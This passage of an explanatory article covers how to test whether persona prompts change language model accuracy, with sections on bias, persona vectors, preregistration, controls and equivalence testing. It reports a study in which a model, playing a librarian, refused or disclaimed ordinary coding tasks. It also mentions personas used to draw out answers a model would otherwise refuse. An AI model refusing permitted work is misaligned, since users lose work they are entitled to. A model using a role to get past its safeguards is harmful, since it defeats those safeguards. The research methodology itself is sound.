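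All 18 personas from groups covered by the test ranked better on bias against their own group than on bias overall. For example, a model given the persona "gay person" was less biased against gay people. But all 18 also ranked worse on accuracy for questions about their own group.

This happened because personas tended to choose their own group when the correct answer was "unknown". They did so 13 points more often than the average persona when that choice was neutral or flattering, and six points more often when it was unflattering. The flattering guesses cancelled out stereotyped ones in the bias score, but both kinds were wrong. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the persona made the model fairer, when it had mostly made the model favour a different group.

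### What changes inside the model

Personas also measurably change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can calculate the average difference between the activations under two prompts, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues derived vectors for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They ran two open-weight models with system prompts that encouraged a trait and others that discouraged it, and used the difference in activations as the trait's vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations made it display the trait without any persona in the prompt. The activations at the end of a prompt also helped predict how strongly the trait would appear in the reply.

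In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues collected activations for 275 roles in three open-weight models. The main direction of variation ran from roles similar to the usual helpful assistant, such as a consultant, to very different ones, such as a ghost. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities.

These experiments show that a role changes a model's internal state, and because the researchers changed the activations directly, they also show that this state affects behaviour. But the behaviour they measured was mostly tone, character and willingness to do harm. A model given a mathematician's role could change internally and sound like a mathematician, yet still make the same mistakes in algebra.

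Accuracy may or may not change too, so it has to be measured separately. In *Persona Vectors*, strong steering during the reply tended to lower MMLU scores. Lu and colleagues kept activations from drifting too far from the assistant end, which reduced harmful replies and left scores on tests of ability largely intact. This matters for safety because people also use personas to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse.

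## How to test a persona effect so that the result holds

Researchers testing a persona can avoid most of the errors of earlier experiments by making a few decisions before they see any results. Psychologists adopted most of these precautions after their own replications failed, but no persona study appears to have used them all.

### State the claim and the smallest effect worth having

Nobody can refute "personas help", because a defender can always point to another task, model or measure. A testable claim specifies all three, as in "Telling a model that it is an expert in the subject of an exam question raises its accuracy by at least one percentage point compared with adding no text." If accuracy stays the same but the answers sound more expert, the claim has failed, and the new observation needs a separate test.

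The one-point threshold in this example is the smallest effect worth having, which should depend on the persona's drawbacks. Six extra words add little to a prompt, so a small gain would justify them. A long description that also makes the answers harder to read needs a larger gain. If researchers have no better basis for choosing a threshold, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect. That is a weak standard for personas because it lets small studies dismiss large effects. On AQuA's 254 questions, effects below about six points would count as negligible, even if only 10% of the questions were discordant.

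### Preregister the test

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, data and analysis, made before the results are known. It prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis or an analysis because it gave the answer they wanted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments with language models. Researchers must record the exact model version, the settings, every prompt word for word, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

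Small details of an analysis can move a result across the threshold for significance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which was not preregistered, describes a p-value that moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed. The analysis program calculated p-values from random reshufflings, and adding another model changed the random numbers for all the comparisons. A less careful team could have stopped at 0.044, but this one fixed the program and disclosed the problem.

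Vaccaro argues that preregistration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost lets researchers try hundreds of versions without leaving a trace. Some researchers doubt that it is useful for such cheap, quick experiments. They have a point, since anyone can check a published prompt on new questions for little money. But until somebody does, readers can't tell how many versions the original team tried.

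A dishonest researcher could also run the experiment first and register the version that worked. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the prompts, the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the test on the first qualifying model to come out, which they couldn't have used to tune their prompts before registering.

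They tried this on two tasks with no true effect, such as whether people had eaten less on the second of two arbitrary days. In 67 cases, a combination of prompt and settings produced a false effect on one model, and in 49 of these the effect disappeared on the next model. In their preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

Some false effects may have survived because the criterion was lenient. In the food task, a score of 53% counted as an effect, but tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs of days would score at least that high about 31% of the time. The method prevents tuning, but a study still needs enough questions. Because the method also tests whether an effect carries over to a new model, a failure on the new model doesn't refute a claim about the old one.

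### Choose prompts on one set of questions and test on another

Held-out prompt selection means using one set of questions to choose a prompt and another to measure its effect. It prevents the kind of inflation found in the results of Kong and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, described earlier.

Before writing any prompts, researchers should divide the questions into one set for developing prompts and another for testing them. Questions about the same passage, or from the same template, belong in the same set. Otherwise, a prompt that happens to suit a passage will seem to work on new material. Researchers should use the test questions only once. If they rewrite the prompt after seeing the result and test it again on the same questions, they are using those questions to select the prompt.

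The baseline deserves the same effort as the persona, because separate test questions don't correct for a harder search for a good expert prompt.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of model decisions on customer complaints, fixed its hypotheses and then ran the main test once, on 1,000 complaints it had held back. Nine of the 12 predictions about the direction of persona differences were correct. The paper reports the three failures because the team had committed to all 12.

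### Sample many wordings

Whether to select a single prompt depends on the claim being tested. A developer who needs one prompt for one application should pick the prompt that does best on the first set of questions and test only that one. A researcher who wants to know whether expert personas help in general should write several dozen wordings, register the list and average the results over all of them, so that the effect of one unusually good or bad wording isn't mistaken for the effect of the persona.

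A study then needs a large sample of wordings, rather than of individual answers. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) applied this rule to simulated people in a cooperation experiment. It sealed 16 persona prompts in advance and counted each complete persona sentence, including the name, age, occupation and traits, as one unit, so running a prompt more often did not count as testing more personas.

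### Include the right comparisons

Suppose the expert persona is "You are an expert in biology." Three comparisons answer different questions:

| Compared with | Example | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | The question alone | Whether adding the persona helps |
| Control persona | "You are a supportive aide." | Whether the expertise matters or any role would do |
| Plain instruction of equal length | "Take care with this biology question." | Whether the role adds anything to an instruction |

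Without the last two, researchers can mistake the effect of extra text, or of an instruction hidden in the persona, for the effect of an identity.

Choosing a control persona is hard. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks. The models were given no persona, the persona of one of two software engineers, or that of a research librarian. The librarian's biography was about as long as the engineers' but had nothing to do with programming, so the team expected it to show the effect of length alone.

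Instead, Claude's average score on the automated tests fell from 92% without a persona to 67% as the librarian. In 55 of 60 replies it included a disclaimer, such as saying it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve replies contained no code and scored zero, which accounts for most of the fall, since the other 48 averaged about 84%. GPT-5.5's average fell only from 97% to 95%.

A persona with an unrelated profession therefore has effects of its own. Paraphrases of "helpful assistant" are safer controls because nothing in them prompts the model to decline the task.

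The study also shows why a persona test needs a comparison condition with a plain instruction. One of the engineer personas cut the length of Claude's replies by 30%, but his biography included a remark that his code was usually shorter than his colleagues'. In no condition was Claude just told to write short code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the character from that of the remark.

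### Score blind and report every condition

Researchers should fix the rules for scoring before the main run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to arithmetic problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A team that can choose the rule after seeing the results could create or hide a persona effect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a report on four preregistered experiments, avoids this by registering one method of extracting answers as the main one and a stricter method as a check.

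Researchers should hide the prompts from any judge and remove phrases that reveal the persona, such as "As a biologist", from the answers. The marking scheme can also favour the persona. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* generated its checklists from the version of each request without a persona and applied them to both answers, so the checklists could not reward an answer for including whatever the role suggested.

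The final report should include every wording, model and measure in the plan, whatever the results. Vaccaro shows what can happen otherwise with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A team could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the effect was robust. (A multiverse analysis makes the whole range visible, as in Crainic, Yee and Koh's *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, which lays out 2,592 combinations of prompt choices.)

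### How to show that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result can't show that a persona has no effect, because a small study will usually miss a real effect. This mistake is common. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant result.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but equivalence testing can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin. Researchers first set the margin, m, usually at the smallest effect worth having. They then run two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a loss of m or more, and the other whether they rule out a gain of m or more. With the usual 5% error rate and a large sample, both succeed if

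(estimate + m) / standard error > 1.645

(m − estimate) / standard error > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −m and +m. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

Lakens gives an example that resembles behavioural priming. In a small study, people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements than a control group of 21 (d = 0.81). A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The replicators had set the margin at 0.384 scale points, the effect the original study would have had a one in three chance of detecting. Both tests were significant (the larger p-value was 0.004), so effects as large as the margin were implausible, but an effect of 0.1 points was still possible.

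The large professor-priming study would also have passed with a margin of one point set in advance, because its estimate of 0.14 points has a 90% interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The test of expert descriptions by Vaugrante and colleagues would have failed. Its 90% interval, using the approximate standard error of 0.8 points, runs from −0.3 to 2.3, so its non-significant result doesn't rule out a gain of two points.

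Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick one just wide enough for the test to succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data, but it doesn't claim equivalence and calls them "exclusion bounds", which show the effects that the data rule out. One of these bounds was so wide that the result counts as inconclusive. By contrast, *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of models that repeat rejected suggestions, registered a margin of ten percentage points before the test.

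Salomon and colleagues also set a margin of 0.3 to test whether the engineer personas left the correctness of the code unchanged. For the engineer who wrote short code, Claude's interval ran from d = −0.65 to 0.31, with the lower end far outside the margin. They therefore reported a small observed loss and did not claim that correctness was preserved.

Such care is unusual. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, performs as well as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance.

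### Two worked designs

Suppose a team wants to know whether expert personas have an effect of one point or more in either direction. It assumes that 10% of questions are discordant and that equivalent wordings differ with a standard deviation of two points. (The second assumption is cautious, about twice the variation suggested by the figures for GPT-4 and MMLU.)

With the formulas given earlier, the variance between questions is about 1,000 (10% of 100²) and the variance between wordings is 4 (2²). The standard error in percentage points is therefore

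standard error = √(1,000 / number of questions + 4 / number of wordings)

With 2,000 questions and 20 wordings, the standard error is √(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.84 points. The 90% interval extends 1.4 points to each side of the estimate, which is farther than the margin, so this study could not show equivalence even if it measured an effect of exactly zero.

With 8,000 questions and 40 wordings, the standard error is √(0.125 + 0.1), or 0.47 points, and the interval extends 0.8 points to each side. This is narrow enough if the estimate is close to zero:

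| Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.7 to +0.9 | Smaller than one point |
| +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.4 | Inconclusive |
| +1.3 | +0.5 to +2.1 | A gain, but perhaps less than one point |
| +2.2 | +1.4 to +3.0 | A gain of more than one point |

The last row is what the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls a minimum-effect test. It checks whether an effect exceeds the smallest worthwhile size, not just zero.

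Even if the true effect is exactly zero, the larger design will show equivalence only about 36% of the time, because the estimate has to fall within 0.22 points of zero. Most such studies will be inconclusive. To raise the chance to 80%, a team needs roughly 16,000 questions and 80 wordings. It could instead accept a margin of two points, and the larger design would then show equivalence about 99% of the time.

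Planning formulas can underestimate how many questions a study needs. Singh calculates that one comparison, with 17.7% of questions discordant, needs 2,730 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within two points. But this formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests required. The version Lakens gives accounts for both and requires about 3,780 questions. With 2,730, the chance of success is only about 60%.

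The number of questions needed also depends on the discordant share. If the share were 30%, close to what Kim and colleagues found on two of their four tests, the 8,000-question design would have an interval of 1.1 points to each side and could never succeed. The team should register a rule for setting the final number of questions, then estimate the share in a pilot. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans like this if the rule exists before the pilot.

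Each question needs only one of the 40 wordings. With 200 questions per wording, the team collects 8,000 answers with a persona and 8,000 without, which is manageable. Finding enough independent questions is harder, since even MMLU has only about 14,000.

Comparing the role with a plain instruction takes more data, because the instruction also needs 40 wordings and the variation among them adds to the error. With 8,000 questions, the interval for that comparison extends about 0.94 points to each side, so it would fit within a one-point margin only if the estimated difference were almost zero.

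### What preregistered prompting studies have found

Several teams preregistered studies of prompts in 2026. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) reports two randomised tests of input format, with 320 samples each, neither of which supported the hypothesis. The team had sealed its plan before generating the random assignments. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that both of its registered hypotheses failed, and labels nearly everything else as exploratory. One hypothesis predicted that a model's stated confidence would rise when a user tried to mislead it, but the confidence fell.

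These studies are too few to show how often preregistered hypotheses about prompts fail, but in them researchers published results that would once have been easy to leave out.

The librarian study, also preregistered, shows that following a registered plan can still produce a misleading result. Its registered analysis found that the effect of personas on correctness differed between Claude and GPT-5.5, with a p-value of about 0.00000004. But that analysis assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task. When Salomon and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks, the p-value rose to 0.12. The study had 480 replies but only 12 tasks, and collecting more replies to the same tasks wouldn't have made up for having so few tasks.

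They also describe what went wrong in earlier versions of the project. Once, a test program produced made-up reply lengths that matched the expected result, and the analysis program would have read them as real data. For the final study, automatic checks kept the experiment from running until the signed plan was in place.

Preregistration can also be rigid. Under the plan for the last experiment in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, any recorded deviation would make every claim merely descriptive. One deviation occurred, and the team applied the rule. A better plan would distinguish a harmless technical fault from a change that could affect the result.

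### What psychology's reforms achieved

Registered reports go further than preregistration because the journal accepts the plan before the results exist. According to *Registered report guidelines Discover*, a publisher's instructions, this "in-principle acceptance" holds only if the researchers complete the approved work and interpret it defensibly. A null result may still be uninformative, so JCR's *Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) advise researchers to choose designs that are likely to be informative and to define what "informative" means for their test.

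Registered reports support their first hypothesis far less often than ordinary papers do, which is the best evidence that they reduce selection. The evidence for preregistration alone is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, citing three papers. In one, from 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. But in 2024 van den Akker and colleagues, whom Vaccaro also cites, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples.

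Neither kind of comparison shows cause and effect, because researchers choose which studies to register. Critics also object that review before data collection takes extra time, and that a plan can force researchers to run an analysis they now consider inferior. Researchers can manage the second problem by reporting the planned analysis alongside the better one.

Multi-laboratory replication has a stronger record. The professor study settled its part of the priming dispute more convincingly than any single laboratory could have. But the method is expensive, and if the shared protocol has a flaw, every laboratory repeats it.

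In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand which results would favour each side, often with a neutral arbiter. Kahneman promoted the method and used it with Matthew Killingsworth after they had reached opposite conclusions about whether happiness stops rising at high incomes. In 2023, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they reanalysed the data and found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people. The professor study, which failed to reproduce Dijksterhuis's effect, had a similar element because he helped write its protocol.

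Such projects need opponents who are willing to cooperate, and neither side has to accept the result. The method suits persona research because the disagreement is specific. Kong and colleagues could supply the role prompts they think are best, Zheng and colleagues could supply the baselines, and both could state in advance what would change their minds.

### The equivalent for language models

Testing a persona effect on many models is the equivalent of repeating a priming study in many laboratories. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same test on different model families and later versions, so that a quirk of one model isn't mistaken for a general effect. If the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of two points, the average over five models has a standard error of 0.9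 points, no matter how many questions each model answers. A study with five models should therefore report each model's result separately and draw only cautious conclusions about models in general.

The exact version of the model has to remain available for retesting. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) treats its results for one model as preliminary because they came from older prompts. The provider had withdrawn that model by the time the team corrected the prompts, before the main experiment. If the weights are not public, researchers should save every prompt and reply.

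Publishing the model's replies lets others rescore them, but none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with the answers needed to check it. Published data also can't show which prompts a team tried and discarded, so they don't replace a registered plan.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no completed registered report on persona prompting. The nearest is the plan for *Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?*, which tests whether models respond to product line-ups as shoppers do. The team has no data yet and intends to repeat the test as new models come out. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a reviewing platform, gives its highest grade for bias control when no data existed before acceptance. Reviewers can't easily confirm this for a study of models, because anyone can generate a model's answers in minutes and not disclose them, a problem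 that rarely arises with human participants. Testing on a model released after acceptance would make the grade credible.

### A checklist for a new persona claim

- **Comparison:** Did the same model do the same task without the persona? Did the study also test a plain instruction of equal length?
- **Selection:** Did the researchers choose the prompt on the questions they report? If so, expect a smaller gain on new ones.
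- **Size:** How many independent questions and how many wordings did they use? A gain of two or three points on a few hundred questions could easily be chance.
- **Scoring:** Could the persona have changed the format, length or number of refusals instead of the quality of the answers? Did the judge know the condition?
- **Null results:** If the claim is "no effect", does the interval exclude every effect large enough to matter?
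- **Completeness:** Is there a dated plan, and does the paper report everything in it?
- **Relevance:** Is the tested model the one you use, and is your task similar?
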